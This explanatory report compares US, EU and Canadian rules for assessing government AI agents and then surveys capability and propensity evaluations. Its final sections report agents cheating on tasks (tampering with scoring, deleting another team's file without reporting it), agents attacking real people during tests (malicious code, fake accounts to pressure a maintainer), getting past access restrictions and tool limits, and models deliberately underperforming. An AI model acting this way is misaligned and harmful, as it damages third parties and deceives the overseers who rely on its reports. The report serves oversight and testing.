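An agency must complete both a test and an impact assessment before deploying AI for a high-impact use. This requirement is the biggest advantage over Canada's form. A vendor's refusal to share the model doesn't excuse the agency from testing, because the agency can query the service and observe the output, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back.

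OMB largely lets the agency decide what to test. It requires testing and plans for reducing risk that reflect "expected real-world outcomes", and asks the agency to identify the expected benefits. It doesn't require hostile inputs, several set-ups or a serious effort to draw out the agent's best performance, and it sets no pass mark. A pay office could run 100 ordinary cases in the vendor's default set-up and probably comply. If the office sent its test data to the vendor, the vendor would be evaluating its own product.

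The impact assessment must include seven items: the intended purpose and expected benefit, the data and model capability, potential impacts, plans for reassessment, costs, the results of an independent review, and a signature from the person who accepts the risk. Although the second item names "model capability", the supporting evidence that OMB lists under it is a summary of the data and its fitness for the intended purpose, so an agency could complete that item without describing what an agent can do with its tools.

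The reviewer must be someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system, and the person accepting the risk must see any comments from the reviewer. Canada requires an outside expert at Level II and above. Canada also publishes its completed assessments, but OMB only requires agencies to document theirs, so outsiders would often lack the material to rescore a US assessment.

OMB is stricter about what happens afterwards. Agencies must monitor high-impact systems in a way designed to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system or its setting. They must also reassess a system after any modification significant enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. This requirement can cover a new model from the vendor or a new connection to a mail server, but it only works if somebody notices the change. If an agency can't reduce the risk adequately, it must stop using the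 AI.

### Pilots, waivers and deadlines

Pilot programmes are exempt from these minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer approves them. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where it can. OMB doesn't define "limited". Canada doesn't exempt pilots that affect real clients.

The exemption could matter a lot for agents, because many will start as pilots. Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) reports a survey of more than 200 government technology executives, which found 53% of agencies exploring or planning agent pilots and another 15% already implementing agents or finished doing so. ServiceNow, which sells agent software, sponsored the survey, so the figures may be too high. A pilot is a reasonable way to learn what an agent can do, but an agent with access to live records can do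 real damage even in a pilot.

A Chief AI Officer can also waive any of the minimum practices, including the test, by finding in writing that complying would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. A waiver is therefore harder to obtain than a finding that the use isn't high-impact, which removes all the duties.

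Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices. After that, they had to stop any high-impact use that didn't comply. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

The memorandum is less clear about when an agency should do this work during a purchase. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes M-25-21 as a more flexible model that leaves more to agencies, and identifies the timing of risk and impact assessments in procurement as a weakness. Timing affects what an agency can learn about an AI agent. Before signing a contract, the agency can make test access and the vendor's results a condition of the sale, but afterwards the vendor may be free to refuse.

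### Later orders and guidance

The executive order of 29 September 2026 didn't change these duties. It told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents but left earlier ones unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It also started work on a new legal definition, which could eventually affect what federal AI rules cover. So far it has mostly caused confusion over names. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using "AI" in December.

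Earlier guidance also left M-25-21 in place. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December 2025 memorandum on buying language models, tells agencies to check free, open-source models against M-25-21 before using them. OPM's August 2026 advice didn't amend M-25-21 either, but agencies that follow the advice will apply M-25-21's rules to fewer hiring tools.

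A different executive order, from June 2026, comes closer to addressing unknown capabilities. It provides for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That classification depends on a model's capabilities in tests, whereas the requirements in M-25-21 depend on how an agency plans to use the model. An agency could therefore install one of the most capable models as an office assistant, decide that the use isn't high-impact, and have no duty under M-25-21 to test what the assistant can do with the agency's files.

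## EU conformity files, rights assessments and model reports

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both what organisations use AI for and what the most powerful models can do. Anyone who builds a system for a listed purpose, such as deciding welfare claims, must write a technical file and check that the system complies with the Act. A public body that uses such a system must assess its effects on people's rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them for large-scale risks, and those that follow the EU's code of practice send the results to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

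The EU therefore requires capability tests that Canada's form lacks. An official filling in a form benefits from these tests only if she receives the results.

The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it, and an organisation that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

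### How a system becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and access to essential public services. (A separate rule covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.) A system falls under Annex III if its intended purpose is one of these uses. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

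In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the European Commission takes the view that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so a provider can't take a system off the high-risk list by having an official approve each result. This is stricter than OPM's approach in the United States, where an official's independent review can keep a hiring tool out of the high-impact category.

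For public benefits, the list covers systems that evaluate eligibility and systems that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The Commission gives examples to show which systems are covered.

| Tool for a benefits office | Status in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags applications for a person to check for fraud | High-risk |
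| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
| Answers factual questions, such as the claimant's age | On the list, but exempt |
| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must review | On the list, but exempt |
| Translates applications | On the list, but exempt |
| Identifies which office should handle an application | Not on the list |

One general-purpose model could do all seven jobs. The chatbots for legal and factual questions might be the same product with different instructions. A case handler using the exempt version could type "Does she qualify?" and would probably get an answer unless the provider had blocked such questions.

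### Declaring a listed system exempt

The exemptions in the table come from Article 6(3). A provider can declare a listed system not high-risk if it intends the system only for one of four roles:

- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
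- doing preparatory work for an assessment

The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or finances. The European Commission wants all four roles read narrowly. For example, it doesn't count a specific recommendation on a case as preparatory work, or labelling documents "useful" and "less useful" as a procedural task.

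The provider makes and records this judgement itself. Its assessment must cover the system's intended purpose, why the system is on the list, which role applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile people. It doesn't have to cover what else the system can do. The Commission confirms that there is no separate risk assessment beyond these conditions. A provider could therefore exempt a tool that summarises medical reports even if the underlying model could also search the web and write to the case file, as long as the provider intends it only to summarise. The duties for high-risk systems would then not apply, so nobody would have to write the technical file or the rights assessment.

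Providers must still register exempt systems in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, slightly weakened the register in July 2026. It removed two items from the entry for an exempt system, including the short summary of the provider's reasons. The public can still see which of the four roles the provider relied on, but not why. The Parliament and Council wanted registration to be more proportionate, which is reasonable for a translation tool. But the Commission also encourages customers to check the register before they buy a system, and they will now learn less from it.

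### The technical file and the self-assessment

The provider of a high-risk system must write the technical file before putting the system on the market or into service. Under Annex IV, the file includes the system's intended purpose, design, data and interaction with other software, any pre-trained models from other companies, human oversight, cybersecurity, and the plan for monitoring the system in use. It also covers the system's capabilities and limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible.

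This is a much better place for evidence about an agent than Canada's form. The Act also requires providers to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define in advance, whereas OMB requires a test but no threshold set beforehand. Suppose a provider sets a limit of one case in 1,000 for its agent writing to the wrong person's record. By the same calculation as for the Canadian pay agent, it would need about 3,000 test cases without such an error to support that figure at the usual 95% confidence level.

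However, the metrics and thresholds only have to suit the intended purpose. For a benefits system, the obvious choices are accuracy and differences between groups of claimants. A provider that had not considered whether its agent could open tax records would have no threshold for such access.

For most systems on the list, the provider then assesses its own compliance under Annex VI. It makes three checks:

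1. Its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. The technical file shows that the AI system complies with the rules for high-risk systems.
3. The design process and the plan for monitoring the system in use match the file.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, and no outsider has to read the file first. Self-assessment of this kind is common in EU product law. A provider has some reason to be careful, because an authority can demand the file later. A public agency may have less reason, because each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined.

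The Omnibus notes that, among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. It also creates codes for the kinds of technology that assessors are competent to examine, one of which covers "other emerging AI technologies", including agentic AI. However, the provider of a benefits agent doesn't need to hire an outside assessor.

### Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and open-ended agents

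The intended purpose determines much of what the file must cover. The Commission wants providers to describe a system's functions clearly enough to make its scope unambiguous. This is easy for a system that sorts visa applications but hard for an agent. "Helps case handlers with disability claims" could include reading a doctor's letter, emailing the doctor or searching the claimant's social media accounts. A provider that describes the purpose broadly has more to test, but if it describes the purpose narrowly, more of what staff actually do with the agent will count as misuse.

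The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. This means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The case handler who asks the factual chatbot for a decision is an example. Hidden instructions on a web page could probably count too, since the page interacts with the agent.

Misuse is a less fitting term when an agent exceeds its task unprompted. In the Canadian guide's example, nobody misused the agent that closed unfinished service requests. The Act can still cover such behaviour, because the provider must also identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks of normal use. More risks should become foreseeable as companies publish incidents. After the Medicare breach, a provider could hardly claim that an agent getting into a government portal was unforeseeable. But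 the initial file will still omit abilities that nobody has imagined.

The Act also requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Connecting a benefits agent to the payment system would presumably qualify. A new version of the underlying model is harder to classify, because its effect on compliance may be unknown until someone tests it. Providers can describe planned changes in the file, which gives them a reason to word those descriptions broadly to avoid a new assessment. But they must also explain how the system will stay compliant, so writing only that "the vendor may update the model" should not be enough.

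Discovering an ability the system already had isn't a modification, because the system hasn't changed. EU law handles this case better than Canada's directive because the provider must update its risk management throughout the system's life, using what it learns from monitoring, and correct a system that doesn't comply. A discovery therefore belongs in the file even if it doesn't trigger a new conformity assessment.

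### Who sets the purpose of a general-purpose tool

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot determines its specific use, and therefore its intended purpose. A user who applies the tool to a high-risk task may then take on the provider's duties.

That seems right for some cases, but the European Commission puts more responsibility on the vendor. If a vendor presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. This is one of the few points where a capability can affect the classification. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't help a vendor whose advertising promotes them.

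If a benefits office uses the tool for eligibility decisions even though the vendor clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses, the office changes the tool's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then write the technical file, although it probably knows much less about the tool than the vendor does.

The Omnibus strengthens the new provider's position in some cases. The original provider of an AI system must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, which is what a respondent needs. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful exclusion can therefore leave the buyer responsible for the file without this right to the vendor's information.

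### The Commission's draft guidelines on agents

The European Commission's main point about agents is that a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting one into harmless-looking parts. Suppose a benefits agent consists of a document sorter, a search tool, a summariser and a module that drafts recommendations. The sorter might qualify for the exemption on its own, but the Commission treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. If that system serves a high-risk purpose, every part of it falls under the high-risk rules.

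*EU AI Act Update*, by Cooper, Hansen and colleagues at the law firm Covington (2026), reads the draft as allowing the exemption only for parts that are truly separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. One sentence in the draft could be read more strictly, as denying the exemption to any part of an agentic system. That sentence cites the wrong paragraph for support, so it may be changed or cut in editing.

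The approach closes a loophole, but it still depends on the system's purpose. An agent that manages an office's calendar is not on the list, no matter how many tools it has. The Commission's passages on agents don't explain how to test permissions, long sequences of actions or unexpected abilities. The guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements.

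The Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. The wording may still change, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The deployer's rights assessment

The fundamental rights impact assessment is the EU document most like Canada's AIA. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must complete one before they first use most systems on the high-risk list. Some banks and insurers must do so too. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended Article 27, which requires six things:

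- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it plans to use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, in light of the provider's information
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The rights assessment has no points or impact levels. It also has no item for capability evaluations, tools or permissions, though a deployer could mention them under specific risks. For that item, the deployer relies on information from the provider, whose instructions for use must describe the system's capabilities and limitations. If the provider has missed an ability, the deployer will probably miss it too.

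The rule on updates is better. A deployer must update the assessment when it considers that any of the six elements has changed "or is no longer up to date". Unlike Canada's rule, this wording clearly covers the late discovery of an existing ability.

The deployer sends the completed template to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale or in use. Public bodies must also put a summary of the findings in the EU database. The public can read most of these summaries but not the full assessments, so outsiders can't examine each answer as they can with PSPC's form.

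The AI Office must produce the template as a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. The Omnibus adds that deployers must be able to reuse parts of their data protection assessments. This will save work, but it may encourage officials to paste in answers about personal data when the new risk comes from an agent's actions. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a software vendor's guide covering the 2026 changes, describes the official template as still in development. Article 27 sets no deadline for it, whereas the Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans.

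The delay leaves time to improve the questionnaire. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already proposed elements for a model template before the EU changed the article. The AI Office could add a question on whether anyone has tested the agent with the tools and permissions it will have in use. An answer of "not tested" would be useful, especially if the authority followed it up.

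### When the rules apply

No public body has to complete the EU's rights assessment yet. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
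| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay gives extra time to prepare but doesn't materially reduce the work.

The last row could matter a lot to benefits offices. A system that goes into service on 1 December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, 32 months longer than one that starts a day later. The earlier system loses this grace period if its design changes significantly. At the current pace of releases, an agent is unlikely to keep the same model for 32 months, so most agents might lose the grace period early. But the Omnibus doesn't settle whether a new model counts as a significant change, and an agency that wants more time has a reason to treat it as a routine update.

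### What developers of powerful models must do

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply whether or not a model has a listed use. Every provider must document its model, with some exceptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models.

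A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters (its adjustable internal values) on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold. Computation is only a rough guide to capability, but the developer can calculate it before anyone has discovered what the model can do. The threshold can therefore trigger testing for unknown abilities, which a question about known abilities can't do.

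Under Article 55, providers of these models must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against security threats

The article doesn't specify most of the method, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives more detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show how they comply, or demonstrate compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

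The Model Documentation Form in the Code's transparency chapter covers a model's size, inputs and outputs, training, data, energy use and intended uses, as well as the types of systems it can be built into, such as autonomous systems. Each field specifies whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream" providers, which build systems on the model. The authorities get their parts only on request. The form has no field for the results of dangerous-capability tests, so a downstream provider could receive all the information meant for it without learning those results.

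### Tests and reports under the Code

The tests come under the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model. They must also look for other systemic risks.

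For each risk, the company must run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. Such testing can still miss things, but none of the government questionnaires discussed so far requires a comparable search for unknown abilities.

The Code also sets a standard for elicitation, which requires evaluators to try to avoid underestimating the model and to prevent it from deliberately performing badly. They can vary its prompts, tools, scaffold and computing time, or train it further. They must at least match the elicitation that relevant malicious users could realistically achieve, and the test conditions must match the expected use. A developer that expects customers to give the model a browser and a long time to work shouldn't test it only as a chatbot. This requirement addresses the problem with the standard setup in ARC-AGI-3,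 but it can't cover every customer's setup. A benefits office, for example, might have unusual tools.

Independent outside evaluators must normally take part as well. The Code makes an exception if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It makes another if the company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The exceptions are understandable because few organisations can do this work, but they mean an outside test isn't guaranteed.

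The company puts the results in a Safety and Security Model Report and normally sends it to the AI Office before releasing the model in the EU. The report describes the model's capabilities and tendencies, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample can be the record of its steps, so the AI Office can check some of the behaviour that produced a score.

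The company must update the report if it has reason to think its case for releasing the model no longer holds, for example because new tools or more computing time have changed what the model can do. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. These updates suit changing capabilities much better than a questionnaire that an agency completes at launch, but the full report goes to the AI Office. The Code requires a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and companies can remove sensitive details.

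### A benefits agent and a new capability

Suppose a national agency builds an AI agent for disability benefits and launches it in March 2028. The agent reads an application, searches other government databases and recommends a decision to a case handler. It runs on a model with systemic risk, which the agency rents from a company that has signed the Code.

The agency is both provider and deployer because it builds the agent under its own name for its own use. The agent recommends decisions on individual claims, so it is high-risk and doesn't qualify for the exemption. The agency must therefore write the technical file, assess its own compliance and complete the rights assessment.

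In July, the company finds that the model can get past the access controls on ordinary government portals if it has a browser and several hours. The agency's tests had covered only accuracy on old claims.

| Document | Would it contain the discovery? | Who holds it? | Would the agency learn of it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Yes, after an update, if the discovery affects the company's case on cyber risk | The company and the AI Office | No |
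| Public summary of the Model Report | Possibly, in general terms | Anyone, if the company publishes one | Only if someone at the agency reads it |
| Model Documentation Form | Probably not | The company; others get the parts meant for them | Probably not |
| Agreement between the company and the agency | It could require the company to disclose it | Both | Yes, if the terms cover it |
| Annex IV technical file | Only after the agency finds out | The agency; the national authority on request | No, because the agency writes it |
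| Rights assessment | Only after the agency finds out | The agency and the national authority | No, because the agency writes it |

In the worst case, the AI Office has an accurate description of the ability, while the agency's file and rights assessment contain nothing about it. All three documents could still comply with the rules. Because a different organisation built the agent, the AI Office supervises only the model, and the national authority supervises the agent. If the company had sold the agency a finished agent based on its own model, the AI Office would generally supervise both.

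If the national authority can't complete an investigation without information about a model, it can ask the AI Office for that information. This helps only once an investigation has started, when someone must already suspect a problem.

The agency's best chance of learning earlier is to ask the company. Signatories of the Code must answer downstream providers' requests for information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. Without having to guess the ability in advance, the agency could ask whether the company knows of anything the model can do that would matter for an agent with access to government databases. The company might withhold some details to protect trade secrets or security, but even a brief answer such as "yes, restrict its browser" would be useful.

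The agency can also use the written agreement that the Act requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. But the duty doesn't explicitly require the model's supplier to pass on each new evaluation result, so the agency should write that into the contract. A clause could require notice within five working days whenever the supplier updates its Model Report because of a capability relevant to agents. Few agencies would have the bargaining power to demand the full report, but a short notice is a modest request.

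The outcome is different if the agency discovers a capability itself. Suppose a case handler notices that the agent can infer a claimant's undisclosed pregnancy from old letters. That is a serious privacy risk, but it probably isn't a systemic risk under the Code, so the company may never have tested for it. The agency would have to add the capability to the technical file and update the rights assessment, but the company and the AI Office might never hear about it.

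Reporting of serious incidents is divided in the same way. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission's proposed template for reporting incidents with high-risk systems is separate from the one for models with systemic risk. If the benefits agent broke into another agency's portal, the national authority could receive a report about the agent and the AI Office a report about the model. Someone would then have to notice that both reports described the same event.

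## How capability evaluations test agents and what they miss

A questionnaire records only what its respondent already knows, so someone else has to test what an agent can do. Developers do most of this testing, alongside a few outside organisations such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A good test can reveal abilities that no official would have thought to list, but it covers only one set-up and one set of tasks, and both affect the result.

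### Taking one evaluation apart

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examines the threat of an AI agent breaking into a company's network by itself. Evaluators need a threat this specific because nobody can design a task for "cyber risk" in general.

AISI then built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, to represent the threat. Reviewers had checked the design for security, and AISI hadn't planted a way in, so the agent had to find one that nobody had intended. If AISI had planted a weakness, success might only have shown that the agent could find weaknesses left for it.

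Evaluators also choose the scaffold and how much effort to put into elicitation. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which makes sense for measuring ability but means the results don't apply to the public versions.

Testers repeat a task because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for its success rate is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. That figure applies only to the test conditions, in which no security team was watching the network and a set-up mistake gave the model a head start.

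People also need a threshold to know what score would change their plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same model, sorts many of its tests by two capability levels, High and Critical. Like Canada's impact level, the capability level helps determine which safeguards are needed, but it depends on what the model can do rather than how a department plans to use it.

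A department could follow the same steps on a small scale. For the hypothetical Canadian pay agent, the threat might be that it changes records outside the case it is working on. The team would run the agent on a copy of the pay records, with the same tools and instructions it will have in use. They would plant errors in neighbouring records that the agent might try to fix, then count the changes it makes outside its case. The team should decide beforehand how many such changes would stop the launch, because almost any number can look acceptable once the launch date is close.

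### METR's time horizon

Zero Energy tests one job, while METR's time horizon covers many, mostly in software. The time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, and it is the measure that had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent on the tasks, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

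P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Because the curve uses the logarithm of t / h, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to 16. The horizon is in human working time, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in much less than 16 hours.

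The next table shows two invented agents that both have a horizon of 16 hours.

| Time a person needs | Success rate if b = 1 | Success rate if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 1 hour | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| 4 hours | 80.0% | 94.1% |
| 16 hours | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 64 hours | 20.0% | 5.9% |

On one-hour tasks, one agent fails about once in 17 attempts and the other about once in 257. A pay office with thousands of short cases would care about this difference far more than about the horizon. However, the steepness of the logistic curve is hard to estimate. METR (2026) explains that the curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks, which tends to make it shallow. This lowers the estimated length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time and raises the 50% horizon. Reasonable alternatives to the curve give recent models a shorter 50% horizon.

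An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Developers have since released stronger models, and METR doesn't measure every release, so a department may not find an estimate for the model it wants to use.

The interval is so wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. In an update, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this cut the interval's upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and the top of Mythos Preview's interval is well above that.

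Still, the estimates are precise enough to surprise people. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts a forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached roughly half that only two and a half months after Opus 4.5's release.

A long horizon gives a department good evidence that an agent can carry out a lengthy software task without help. An official who expected the agent to do little more than fill in forms should probably reconsider how to supervise it. But the horizon doesn't show whether the agent understands a collective agreement, and the department would have to test that on its own cases.

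### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Zero Energy and the time horizon both measure capability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* distinguishes capability from propensity. Roughly, an agent has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, and a propensity is something it tends to do. An accountant may know how to embezzle and never do it. An office that lets an agent edit pay records already knows that the agent can corrupt them, but needs to find out how often it will.

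In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results on one such tendency. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated every variant five times. Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

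| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so models with similar scores in the table could easily be in the wrong order. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the top and bottom scores, so a buyer could act on that gap.

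Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, which can hide a lot. A model that cheated in one run in five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%. An office whose work resembled that one scenario would face a rate of 20%. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a buyer can look for the one closest to her own. The ranking also changes with the tendency. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in outside material, which may matter more for an agent that reads letters from the public. (Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers.)

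Cheating is also harder to count than a break-in. AISI used an AI monitor to read the full record of each run, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its transcript reviews. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by building shortcuts into its tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes one. The count should be reliable for those shortcuts, but an agent may find others.

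### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It left them connected to the internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. It ran the challenge 122 times across several models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the internet against real people and organisations.

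Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported in October that the model took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. If both organisations counted in the same way, the other models did so in 1 of their 79 runs. A respondent who saw only the overall rate of 8% would therefore have underestimated the rate for Mythos 5 (21%) and overestimated the rate for the other models (about 1%).

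In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says in its October report that this caused no real-world harm, while Anthropic describes the actions in the nine runs as having affected real people and organisations. Both statements can be true, because the deception targeted a real person even though it failed, but the maintainer had never agreed to take part in a safety test.

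The challenge was meant to measure hacking skill, not whether an agent would deceive a stranger. AISI found out about the deception because its security staff were watching the network around the test. An evaluator who checked only whether each agent retrieved the data could have missed the most important result.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups them into four kinds: Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a restriction, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified the agencies and considers the real-world impact minimal. Like Services Australia before the Medicare breach, these agencies couldn't have assessed the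 agent, because it belonged to somebody else.

Even a company that holds all the records can struggle to find such events. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but the scan left out a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely and found nothing else as serious. A department would need a record of every step its agents took to attempt even a small version of this search.

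AISI later tested for the July behaviour directly. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI checked whether the model would attack outsiders when told only to complete a cyber evaluation. Language models simulated the whole scenario, so the agent's actions could not affect real people. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and created fake identities to deceive developers.

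OpenAI's own test of restraint had ranked two of these models in the opposite order, with GPT-6 Astra well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The results could both be right, since the tests used different tasks. But two officials who had each read about a different test could both have cited good evidence, and they would have disagreed about which model was safer.

### Poor set-ups and recognised tests

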